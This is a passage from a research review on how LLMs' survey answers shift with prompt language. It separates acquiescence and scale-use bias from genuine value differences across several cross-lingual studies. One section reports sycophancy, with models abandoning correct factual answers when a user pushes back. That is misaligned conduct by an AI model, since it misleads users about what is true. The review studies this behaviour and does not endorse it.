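The researchers measured the effect of language with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, 0.30 for Gemini and 0.35 for Claude. They describe these effects as small to moderate.

Claude and GPT-4o mini each agreed with survey items most often in Arabic. But Claude also disagreed more in Arabic than in any other language except Spanish, which weakens the evidence of acquiescence. The usual index of acquiescence subtracts disagreements from agreements. On that index, Arabic ranks first of the six languages for GPT-4o mini but fourth for the other two models.

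All three models gave their fewest neutral replies in Arabic. This loosely resembles how people in Egypt, Lebanon and Oman often choose the end points of a scale. But a chatbot that replies neutrally is often refusing to take sides on a sensitive subject rather than choosing the middle of a scale. The models could also give fewer neutral replies in Arabic because their developers' training in caution works less well in that language.

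Other results fit the human data poorly. Evidence from people suggests that results should be similar in Latin American Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, but Gemini agreed with 35 per cent of the opinions in Spanish and 2 per cent in Portuguese. A flaw in the prompts may contribute to this difference, since the Spanish example in the paper lacks the question about the model's stance.

Aldahlawi and colleagues also counted the opinions that each model agreed with in only one language. There were 118 for GPT-4o mini, 109 for Gemini and 35 for Claude. Arabic accounted for most of them in GPT-4o mini and Claude, and Chinese for the largest share in Gemini. The Arabic cases were mainly opinions against feminism and abortion. A general tendency to agree should have produced agreement with opinions on both sides, so the models seem to have responded to what the opinions said. The evidence is only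 suggestive, because a general tendency to agree would produce a similar pattern if the set contained more opinions against feminism than for it.

The study's prompts cover four topics. It measured a change in answers, but its counts do not balance opinions for and against each position, so they cannot distinguish a habit of agreeing from a different view of abortion.

### Sycophancy and acquiescence

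Aldahlawi and colleagues call what they measured sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with the user. Acquiescence does not require a user with an opinion, since the statements in a questionnaire need not be anyone's view. Okada and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy, which depends on the particular user, from socially desirable responding, which follows the norms of society. The "friend" in the prompts falls in between, because the model may treat the friend's opinion as a hint about the user's own.

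Tests of sycophancy often measure behaviour that has little to do with rating scales. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models factual multiple-choice questions in six languages and then pushed back, for example by writing that most people disagreed. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, a small Qwen model did so 64 per cent of the time in English and 10 per cent in Japanese. A small Llama model abandoned correct answers most often in Russian.

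GPT-5.4 mini, the newest of the three, gave way much less often. Its sycophancy rate was highest in English (26 per cent) on the misconception questions, but highest in Japanese (30 per cent) on a set of general-knowledge questions. If sycophancy came from the habits of each language's speakers, the order of the languages should be roughly the same for every model and set of questions. A model could also resist this kind of pressure and still favour "agree" in a questionnaire, so sycophancy rates cannot replace an index of acquiescence.

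### Score shifts between translated questionnaires

Xie and colleagues collected 21 psychological questionnaires, with 777 questions and 112 subscales, and machine-translated them from English into seven other languages, with two researchers checking samples. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt asked each model to play a person taking a psychological test, which raised the share of usable answers from 70 to 90 per cent.

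In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in another language differed from the English ones by between 5 and 20.2 per cent of the maximum score, or about a quarter of a point to one point on a five-point item. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Chinese and Japanese answers scored about 9 per cent higher on the emotional side of perfectionism, and Japanese answers 6.4 per cent lower on optimism.

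These results again show changes in answers, and Xie and colleagues did not calculate acquiescence, extreme responding or midpoint responding for any language. Response style or translation could have caused some of the shifts, but the large Arabic difference on a religious subject looks more like a difference in content. Bilingual people do not always answer consistently across their languages, as the studies in the previous section show. Xie and colleagues believe that people do, and contrast models with them on this point.

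In the Lithuanian research, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared languages by having models answer for 30 of the employees with both the Lithuanian and the English wording. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. The gap ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.80 for one version of Grok 4.1 Fast. Language clearly affected the answers, but the researchers don't report separate style indices for Lithuanian and English.

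The most favourable result for this view comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), in which models predicted how people in various societies would rate the appropriateness of a behaviour. With English prompts, the predictions varied too little between societies. Prompts in the local language removed 22 to 69 per cent of that shortfall, though they reduced the error within each society by at most 0.11 scale points. Harzing's students also differed less between countries when they answered in English. The resemblance between models and students could come from scale habits the models learned, but better knowledge of local norms or differences between translations would also explain the models' result.

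### The missing comparison with people

The view's central prediction is that models should choose more middle answers in Japanese and more end points in Arabic, because people do. No study appears to have tested this directly by calculating response-style indices for each prompt language and comparing the languages' ranking with that in human data.

Testing this view would require several answer formats. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared two models' simulated respondents with European Social Survey data from 30 countries. The response format determined whether a model ranked the countries in the correct order or in reverse. If rankings of languages depend as much on the format, a match with human data in a single format could be a coincidence.

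## The view that the styles belong to the model and the questionnaire

On the second view, a model's response habits come from how developers built it and how researchers asked the question, rather than from the response styles of people who speak the prompt language. A model may favour high numbers, the word "no" or the middle of the scale without resembling any human population. If so, correcting its Polish answers with what psychologists know about Polish respondents could make the results worse.

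The broadest evidence for this view concerns directional bias, the tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. Examples include acquiescence and a tendency to disagree. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared this bias in 56 models and 20,993 people.

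### Separating attitude from bias

Meyer and colleagues write each answer as a sum:

answer = m + k × (attitude − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The attitude and the bias belong to the respondent, while the noise varies from item to item. The researchers measured personality and therefore call the attitude a trait, but the algebra is the same. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise:

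forward mean = attitude + bias

reverse mean = 2m − attitude + bias

A stronger attitude raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, whereas a positive bias raises both. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the attitude, and half their sum gives the bias:

attitude = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − m

The same formulas work for one model answering in two languages. In this invented example, the model answers a balanced questionnaire about women's employment on a five-point scale:

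| Prompt language | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Attitude | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Y | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

In language X, half the difference between the means is 0.4, which added to the midpoint of 3 puts the attitude at 3.4. Half their sum is 3.8, so the bias is 0.8. In language Y, the attitude is also 3.4, but the bias is 0.2. The attitude toward women's employment is therefore equally favorable in both languages.

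A survey with only the forward-keyed items would show a gap of 0.6 points, with more approval in X. With only the reverse-keyed items, the flipped averages would be 2.6 in X and 3.2 in Y, which is the same gap but with more approval in Y. Which language seemed more progressive would depend on the items the researchers chose.

In the equation, bias adds the same amount to every answer, and there is no term for extreme or midpoint responding. Suppose a model has an attitude of 4.4 and no directional bias, but moves every answer halfway towards the middle. Its forward mean falls from 4.4 to 3.7 and its reverse mean rises from 1.6 to 2.3. The formulas then give an attitude of 3.7 and a bias of zero, so midpoint responding looks like a milder opinion.

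### What the 56 models and the people did

The equation also predicts that respondents' forward and reverse means correlate negatively if the respondents differ mainly in attitude, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

The covariance of the two means, which measures whether they rise and fall together, makes this exact. The constant 2m has no effect on it, and the terms that combine attitude with bias cancel out. This leaves:

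covariance = variance of bias − variance of attitude

If attitude and bias are also independent of each other, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation, r. The share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is then:

bias share = variance of bias ÷ (variance of attitude + variance of bias) = (1 + r) ÷ 2

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, with roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They took the human answers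 from an existing dataset.

| Trait | Correlation of forward and reverse means, people | Correlation of forward and reverse means, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 − 0.82) ÷ 2 = 9 per cent in people and (1 + 0.68) ÷ 2 = 84 per cent in models. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 9 to 16 per cent in people and from 81 to 90 per cent in models.

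Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations for models were still between 0.55 and 0.74 without them. Trouble with negation does not explain the result either, because no correlation changed by more than 0.08 when the researchers left out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation.

Some models were biased towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. This counts against sycophancy as the general cause, since training that rewards agreeable replies should push models in the same direction. A tendency to give socially desirable answers does not explain the bias either, because it raises agreeableness and lowers neuroticism, and the formulas would treat those changes as differences in traits. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open. They found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and behavioural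 tasks, so it seems to depend on the form of the questions as well as on the model.

The study also covered 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. For all 29 measures, the researchers calculated how strongly the items correlated with one another after flipping the reverse-keyed answers. Psychologists usually take high correlations as a sign that the items measure one thing. In models, these correlations depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items:

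| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, over the 29 measures, between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items | −0.41 | −0.95 |

On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models scored 0.85 to 0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of a questionnaire's internal consistency. Alpha fell to about zero on balanced measures. This held in all ten test conditions, which varied the order of the options, whether the model saw earlier items and how the researchers obtained the answer.

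This problem could also affect the Portrait Values Questionnaire, because all its items are scored in the same direction. A model that answers "like me" to almost everything, to a degree that differs between languages or runs, could produce a high alpha without having stable values. But Meyer and colleagues did not test value questionnaires, so it is unknown how well their percentages apply to them.

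### Large bias or small differences in attitude

A bias share of 84 per cent means that bias accounts for 84 per cent of the differences between respondents, not 84 per cent of each answer. The share can be high simply because respondents hardly differ in attitude.

Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points among both people and models. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 0.8 among people and only 0.13 among models, the bias share is 12 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Bias would vary equally in both groups, and the shares would differ only because the models' attitudes are more alike.

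Some version of this view is part of the explanation. People's estimated traits were widely spread, while the models' clustered near the midpoint. Developers may train their assistants towards similar personalities, which would pull the estimates together. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", also make little sense for a model, and answering them at the midpoint would have the same effect.

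The bias itself was also larger in many models than in people, especially in open-weight models. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double it on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people, and by that standard even the proprietary models were consistently more biased. But averaging cancels individual biases that point in opposite directions, so this comparison understates how biased individual people are.

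Greater capability reduces the bias only somewhat. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between bias size and the logarithm of parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models had less bias than open-weight ones on every trait, but the difference was significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus still produced noticeably different profiles from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Both models now have successors, which may be less biased.

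The study compares models, not prompt languages, but its logic also applies to language comparisons. If a model's attitudes are nearly the same in every language, even a small difference in bias can account for most of the gap between two languages.

### A pull towards "no" in English

Daniel Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for acquiescence by having five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, classify legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. A model with human-like acquiescence should answer "yes" to the plain yes/no question more often than it chooses "valid" in the neutral one.

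In English, by contrast, the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31 to 203 per cent. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option 1,265 times in the neutral version and answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes/no version. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no" in English, even where "no" implies agreement. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. In German, the number of such answers more than tripled for the Mistral model and fell by 24 per cent for GPT-4o.

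The neutral question is a weak baseline because the option that later became "yes" always came first. A model that favours the first option in a list would choose "valid" too often in the neutral version. It would then give fewer "valid" answers in the yes/no version, even without a bias towards "no".

Braun's counts allow a comparison without the neutral question. "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" call for opposite answers, so a consistent model with no bias should answer "yes" to half of the two sets combined. The shares below are calculated from these counts.

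| "Yes" answers to the agree and disagree questions combined | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

By this measure, four of the five models favoured "yes" in English, and GPT-4o favoured neither answer. The reported tendency towards "no" therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

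The new figures are not clear evidence of acquiescence either. A model that overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" would also answer "yes" too often if it treated most of the statements as true. This could explain the English results for the small Llama model and Gemma, but not those for Mistral and the larger Llama model, which answered "yes" to fewer than half of the "agree" questions.

The language in which a model answers "yes" most often also varies between models, which counts against the idea that models learned the habit from each language's speakers. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" most often in Polish and least often in English, while Mistral did so most often in English and least often in German. Every model answered "yes" more than half the time in Polish, although Polish respondents disagreed unusually often in Harzing's data.

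These comparisons between languages are weak, however, because each language had its own dataset. The English texts covered seven tasks, including recognising definitions and hearsay, while the German and Polish texts each covered only one, identifying void or abusive contract clauses. Differences that appear to come from language may therefore come from the tasks. Legal classification also has correct answers, so a model's behaviour there may not carry over to questions about religion or family life.

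### Missing end points and misread statements in Lithuanian

The two Lithuanian audits by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė allow a more direct comparison with people. GPT-5.4 mini chose an end point in 2.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 27 per cent for the employees, even though the prompt told the models to use the full scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had added that instruction because several models kept to the middle in pilot runs.

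In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's first audit, acquiescence varied with the developer. All six Claude models agreed less than the employees, by 0.13 to 0.54 human standard deviations, while all four proprietary OpenAI models agreed more, by 0.21 to 0.89. The models all answered the same items in the same language and played the same people. If they had all learned a Lithuanian response style from Lithuanian text, the developer should not have mattered so much. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, although the audit did not test this.

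A high acquiescence score can also come from misreading reverse-keyed statements. Suppose a respondent with an attitude of 4 and no bias has a forward mean of 4 and a reverse mean of 2. A habit of agreeing that adds half a point to every answer raises the means to 4.5 and 2.5. If the respondent instead misreads half of the reverse-keyed statements as forward-keyed, the means are 4 and 3. The formula gives a bias of 0.5 in both cases, but misreading lowers the estimated attitude from 4 to 3.5, while a habit of agreeing leaves it unchanged.

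Comparing the model's answers with human answers, separately for ordinary and reverse-keyed items, can distinguish the two explanations. A habit of agreeing raises agreement with both kinds of item, but when people's attitudes are mostly positive, as the employees' were, misreading raises it only for reverse-keyed items.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made this comparison in their second audit. Besides models that write their answers as text, they tested 14 "decision models", a type that became widely available in the autumn of 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each point of the scale instead of writing text. The figures below show how much more or less a model agreed than the employees did, in standard deviations of the human acquiescence index.

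| Model | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, text | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna, text | −0.66 | +1.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision model | +0.78 | +2.18 |
| Kev 4B, decision model | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, decision model | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| Solar Decide Flash, decision model | +3.41 | +3.68 |

For five of the decision models, including Kev 4B and Microsoft-Decision-1, almost all of the extra agreement came from reverse-keyed items, which fits misreading better than acquiescence. Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", while the employees averaged 1.86. That statement contains no "not", so the difficulty is not limited to explicit negation. Solar Decide Flash agreed much more than the employees with both kinds of item, as it would if it had a true habit of agreeing. GPT-5.4 mini showed little sign of either problem.

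GPT-6 Luna appears twice because OpenAI offers it in both forms. Its overall acquiescence was 0.53 standard deviations above the employees' when it wrote text and 1.48 above when it returned probabilities. The way of asking may therefore change a response style as much as the choice of model does. But the employee's profile was in English in the prompt for the version that returned probabilities and in Lithuanian for the version that wrote text, and the researchers could not confirm that the same underlying model produced both sets of answers.

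Estimates of acquiescence also depend on how it is calculated. The first version of the earlier audit reported that GPT-5.4 mini was 1.29 standard deviations more acquiescent than the employees. Its index subtracted the mean score on reverse items from the mean score on forward items. This difference measures how well a respondent distinguishes the two kinds of item, so someone who agrees with everything scores zero. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later replaced the index and corrected an inconsistency in how they had coded the human and model answers. Together, these changes reduced the figure to 0.21.

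One result from these audits seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues. In all 31 models for which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the check, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they do in people. This is probably because the models played employees with different profiles, so their attitudes could vary, whereas each model in the personality study answered once, as itself. The bias share therefore depends on the survey as well as the model. It should be lower in a survey that varies the country cue than in one that changes only the prompt language, if the cue changes the attitudes the model expresses.

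### Bias that a model has in one language and not another

A bias can originate in the model and still vary with the prompt language. Developers may have trained the model less thoroughly in one language, or the model may favor some answer labels more strongly in translation. In the invented example, the model had a bias of 0.8 in language X and 0.2 in language Y, which could happen without the model having copied people's response styles.

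The first two views predict different patterns in such gaps. If models copy human response styles, the languages should rank in the same order in every model and in human surveys, whereas if the bias comes from training and question format, the order may differ from one model or questionnaire to the next.

The best available data on such gaps come from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's comparison of Lithuanian and English wording. Some items changed much more than others between the two languages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average change was 0.30 points, but one item changed by 2.10. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 0.15 and the largest change was 0.90. A difference in directional bias alone would move all the items on a scale by roughly the same amount and in the same direction, so shifts this large on single items point to their translation or content. A smaller bias common to all the items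 could also be present.

Thirteen of the 68 items are reverse-keyed. For the two scales that contain these items, the researchers could estimate attitude and bias separately in each language. They have not reported those estimates, and it remains unknown how much of the gap between Lithuanian and English comes from bias.

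## The view that languages also draw out different values

On the third view, part of the gap between a model's answers in two languages is a real difference in values. Models learn from what people write, and people who write in Polish, Arabic or English differ, on average, in their opinions about religion, family and work. A question in Polish may therefore lead a model to express opinions that are common among people who write in Polish.

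*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) describes earlier findings that make this view plausible. An early multilingual model tended to answer factual questions with information from the culture of the prompt language. Later models judged political figures who support Chinese values more favourably when prompted in Chinese.

The weaker form of this view is that a model expresses consistently different values in different languages. The stronger form is that these values also match those of each language's speakers. A model could be more traditional in Czech than in French without resembling Czech speakers, in which case only the weaker form would be true.

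### 5,760 versions of each question

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested whether a model behaves like a polyglot with one set of opinions or like many monolingual speakers who disagree with one another.

Their questions came from the European Values Study's national questionnaires, so human survey translators had produced every version. The languages were Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Of the 24 questions, 15 had a five-point agreement scale. The other nine asked how concerned the respondent was about the living conditions of various groups, such as neighbours or the unemployed.

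The researchers put each question to a model in every combination of four features:

- the 120 possible orders of the five options
- the eight languages
- letters or numbers as option symbols
- nothing, a space or a line break at the end of the prompt

This gives 120 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 5,760 versions of each question. The researchers used the first-token method, taking the option symbol with the highest probability as the answer.

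The researchers first gave ten of the questions to more than thirty open-weight models, but most answered too erratically to be useful. Only seven gave their most common answer in more than 40 per cent of the versions, on average, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. These seven were instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The most consistent, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, chose the same option in 59 per cent of the versions of a question. This rose to 77 per cent when the researchers merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree, as they did for most of the analysis.

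### How much the language reveals about the answer

Labat and colleagues measured the effect of language using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same answer, 1 if it splits evenly between two answers and about 1.58 if it splits evenly between three.

mutual information = entropy of all answers − average entropy of the answers within each language

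Suppose a model answers only "agree" or "disagree" and receives half its prompts in French and half in Czech:

| "Agree" in French | "Agree" in Czech | Entropy of all answers | Average entropy within a language | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model agrees half the time overall in all three cases, but its answer doesn't depend on the language in the first case and depends entirely on it in the last.

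The same calculation works for the other three features of the prompt. These are the averages over the 24 questions, in bits:

| Model | Language | Option order | Symbol | Final character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
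| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Language removes between about a sixth and a third of the uncertainty in a model's answers, while the symbol and the final character hardly matter. Labat and colleagues conclude that language is the most informative of the four features, although order has the higher figure in four of the seven models. They base this ranking on a normalised measure:

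normalised mutual information = 2 × mutual information ÷ (entropy of the answers + entropy of the prompt feature)

On this measure language comes out ahead in every model. For the large Llama, the values are 0.082 for language and 0.050 for order.

The normalised measure favours language, however, because there are far more orders than languages. Eight equally common languages have an entropy of 3 bits, and 120 equally common orders have an entropy of 6.9 bits. If the answers split evenly three ways, the normalised value would be 0.69 if language alone determined them and 0.37 if order alone did.

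The raw figures, by contrast, exaggerate the effect of order, because each order has only 48 answers, compared with 720 for each language, and small groups differ more by chance. By a standard approximation, chance alone would produce about 0.03 bits for order and 0.002 for language. The chance figure for order is about as large as order's biggest lead in the table. The approximation also treats the 48 answers as independent. If the symbol and final character made no difference, each order would have only eight independent answers, one per language, and the chance figure would be about 0.18 bits. Language therefore probably matters at least as much as order, but the normalised figures exaggerate its lead.

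Instruction training seems to make the differences between languages visible. On the first ten questions, the mutual information between the large Llama base model's choices and answer order was 0.93 bits, compared with only 0.015 bits for language. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 0.20 and 0.24 bits. A model that chooses mainly by position cannot show different opinions in different languages, even if it learned them from its training text.

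### The questions that divide the languages

The effect of language varied a great deal between questions. These four had the highest mutual information with language and the four with the lowest, averaged over the seven models:

| Statement | Bits |
|---|---|
| To develop your talents fully, you need a job | 0.56 |
| Adult children have the main duty to care for a seriously ill parent | 0.43 |
| Work should always come first, even at the cost of spare time | 0.39 |
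| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 |
| There are more important things in life than protecting the environment | 0.16 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 |
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.12 |

On the statement about men's right to a job, "disagree" was every model's most common answer in every language. The models' answers also supported same-sex parents and a willingness to pay for the environment, which the researchers label a question about environmental taxes. The only exceptions came from the small Qwen model, which was neutral in one language on each of these two questions. By contrast, on the statement that people need a job to develop their talents, the largest Qwen model mostly agreed in three languages, was neutral in four and disagreed in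 one.

Labat and colleagues suggest that developers train models to avoid harm, which gives the models firm positions on discrimination and the environment in every language. Developers may give less attention in training to questions about the work ethic and family duty, so the models' answers to those questions could differ between languages.

A response style could produce a similar pattern, because it changes the recorded answer only where the model is close to the border between two options. Suppose answering in Czech moves a model half a point toward agreement on a five-point scale. A position of 1.2 would rise to 1.7 and still count as disagreement, but 3.2 would rise to 3.7 and change from neutral to agreement. The bias would then show up on questions about work and family but not on questions about discrimination.

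But uncertainty alone does not explain why answers vary more by language on some questions than on others. The models' answers had the same average entropy, 1.34 bits, on whether people exaggerate environmental threats and on whether work should always come first. Yet language accounted for 0.20 bits on the first statement and 0.39 on the second. A uniform tendency to agree should have affected both about equally, so the difference suggests something specific to the statements, which could be the models' values or the translators' wording.

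### What crossing orders with languages does not control

Every language had all 120 option orders, so each option appeared equally often in each position. A preference for the first option therefore cannot make a model agree more in Czech than in French, but it can still raise the mutual information. If a model always agreed in German and always chose the first option in Czech, the two languages would yield about 0.40 bits, even though the Czech answers reflected no opinion.

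Changing the order of the answer options does not remove acquiescence, because a model inclined to agree favors "agree" wherever it appears. Nor does it remove the effect of a Czech label for "agree" that is milder or stronger than the French one. In all four questions with the largest language effect, agreement means a stronger commitment to work or family duty. Without reverse-keyed counterparts, more traditional values in one language cannot be distinguished from a greater readiness to agree.

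Some of the questionnaires also contain a country cue. For example, the English version asks about priority for "British people" in hiring and about elderly people in Great Britain. This does not seem to explain the results, since the five questions that name a country average 0.24 bits of mutual information, compared with 0.25 for all 24.

Labat and colleagues therefore show that language systematically affects the models' answers and that the effect depends on the question, as the weaker claim predicts. They cannot tell how much of the effect comes from values. Testing the stronger claim would also require comparing the models with people, which they did not do.

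### Changing the language or naming the country

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn made that comparison for 11 countries, each paired with one language. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Values Survey Module. The latter is a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede that yields scores on six cultural dimensions. Native speakers corrected the translations. The dataset contains 332,640 answers.

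In one condition, the prompt was in the local language and asked the model to reply as a human. Without that instruction, models switched between answering as a person and as an AI. GPT-4, for instance, sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, explaining that it had no need for leisure. In the two other main conditions, the prompt told the model to reply as a person from a particular country, in the local language or in English.

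The researchers used the six dimensions and the 23 World Values Survey questions on which countries differed enough. For each, they correlated the models' average answers for the countries with people's average answers.

| Prompt | Average correlation, Hofstede dimensions | Average correlation, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language and country cue | 0.28 | 0.38 |
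| English and country cue | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language moved the answers about as much as naming the country did. On the World Values Survey, the average spread between countries, as a share of the mean, was 0.16 when only the language changed, 0.18 when an English prompt named the country, and 0.21 among human respondents. But the changes due to language mostly had little relation to how people's answers differed between countries.

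The prompts for Egypt illustrate this. Here the correlations run across the World Values Survey questions and compare the models' overall pattern of answers with those of two populations:

| Prompt | Correlation with Egyptians | Correlation with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, no country named | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Arabic and country cue | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| English and country cue | 0.48 | 0.39 |

When the prompt was in Arabic and named no country, the models' answers resembled those of Germans far more than those of Egyptians. In every condition, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

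Results on some questions fit the stronger claim better. With language alone, the average correlation with people's answers was 0.55 for the importance of religion, 0.54 for whether sex before marriage is justifiable and 0.62 for casual sex. A pull towards low numbers in the languages of more religious countries could explain part of this, because low numbers mean "very important" for religion and "never justifiable" for sex. But the same pull should also have raised the correlations for suicide and abortion, which were only 0.08 and 0.30. The models therefore probably do pick up some real differences in attitudes to religion and sex.

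Translation complicates even this result. The German survey asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which is narrower than "casual sex" in English. German respondents and the models answered this narrower question. Their answers can therefore shift in the same direction because they read the same wording, even if the models haven't learned any German values.

The advantage of English prompts with a country cue also has more than one possible explanation. The models may follow instructions better in English. Or the local languages may add differences in scale use or translation that obscure what the models know about each country, whereas the English prompts use the same answer labels for all 11. Comparing local-language prompts with and without the country cue avoids this problem because the language stays the same, and the cue clearly helped in that comparison.

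A country cue changes the task, however. When a model answers as an Egyptian would, its answers reflect information or assumptions about Egyptians. The prompts that change only the language test more directly whether languages draw out different values.

### The same comparison in newer models

Later models behave similarly. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used seven languages and 13 combinations of language and country, such as Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

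Besides prompts that changed only the language, they tried three kinds of country cue, all in the local language. The user could say "I am from Egypt", ask the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or ask how someone from Egypt would answer. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the distance for a plain English prompt. A positive figure means that the answers moved closer to people's:

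| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from the country | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on the same scale, but in three of the four models it left them slightly further from people's answers. Asking for a prediction moved the answers most in every model. Even then, GPT-5.4's average distance from people's answers fell only from 0.343 to 0.270.

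The predictions improved most on religion. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult, and Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the survey results than its plain answers in English. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models capture large, familiar contrasts between countries better than small ones. All the cues were in the local language, so their study cannot show whether English would have worked better, as it did for Bulté and Rigouts Terryn.

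In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models simulate groups of people from 59 countries, defined by characteristics such as age, education and income. Prompts in a group's native language generally made the simulated answers more accurate, although the effect depended on the model. Because the prompts already described the population, this is evidence that language can improve a prediction, but it doesn't show that language alone changes the values a model expresses.

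Jian and colleagues also compared whole distributions of answers instead of averages. A model that was too certain of one option in English and spread its probabilities more widely in Arabic could become more accurate without any change in its average opinion. Their result could therefore reflect a change in values, scale use or both.

### Holding the language constant

If researchers prompt a model in a different language for each society, differences in how it uses the scale in each language can look like differences between the societies. Researchers can avoid this by asking about several societies in the same language, as Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling did in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*.

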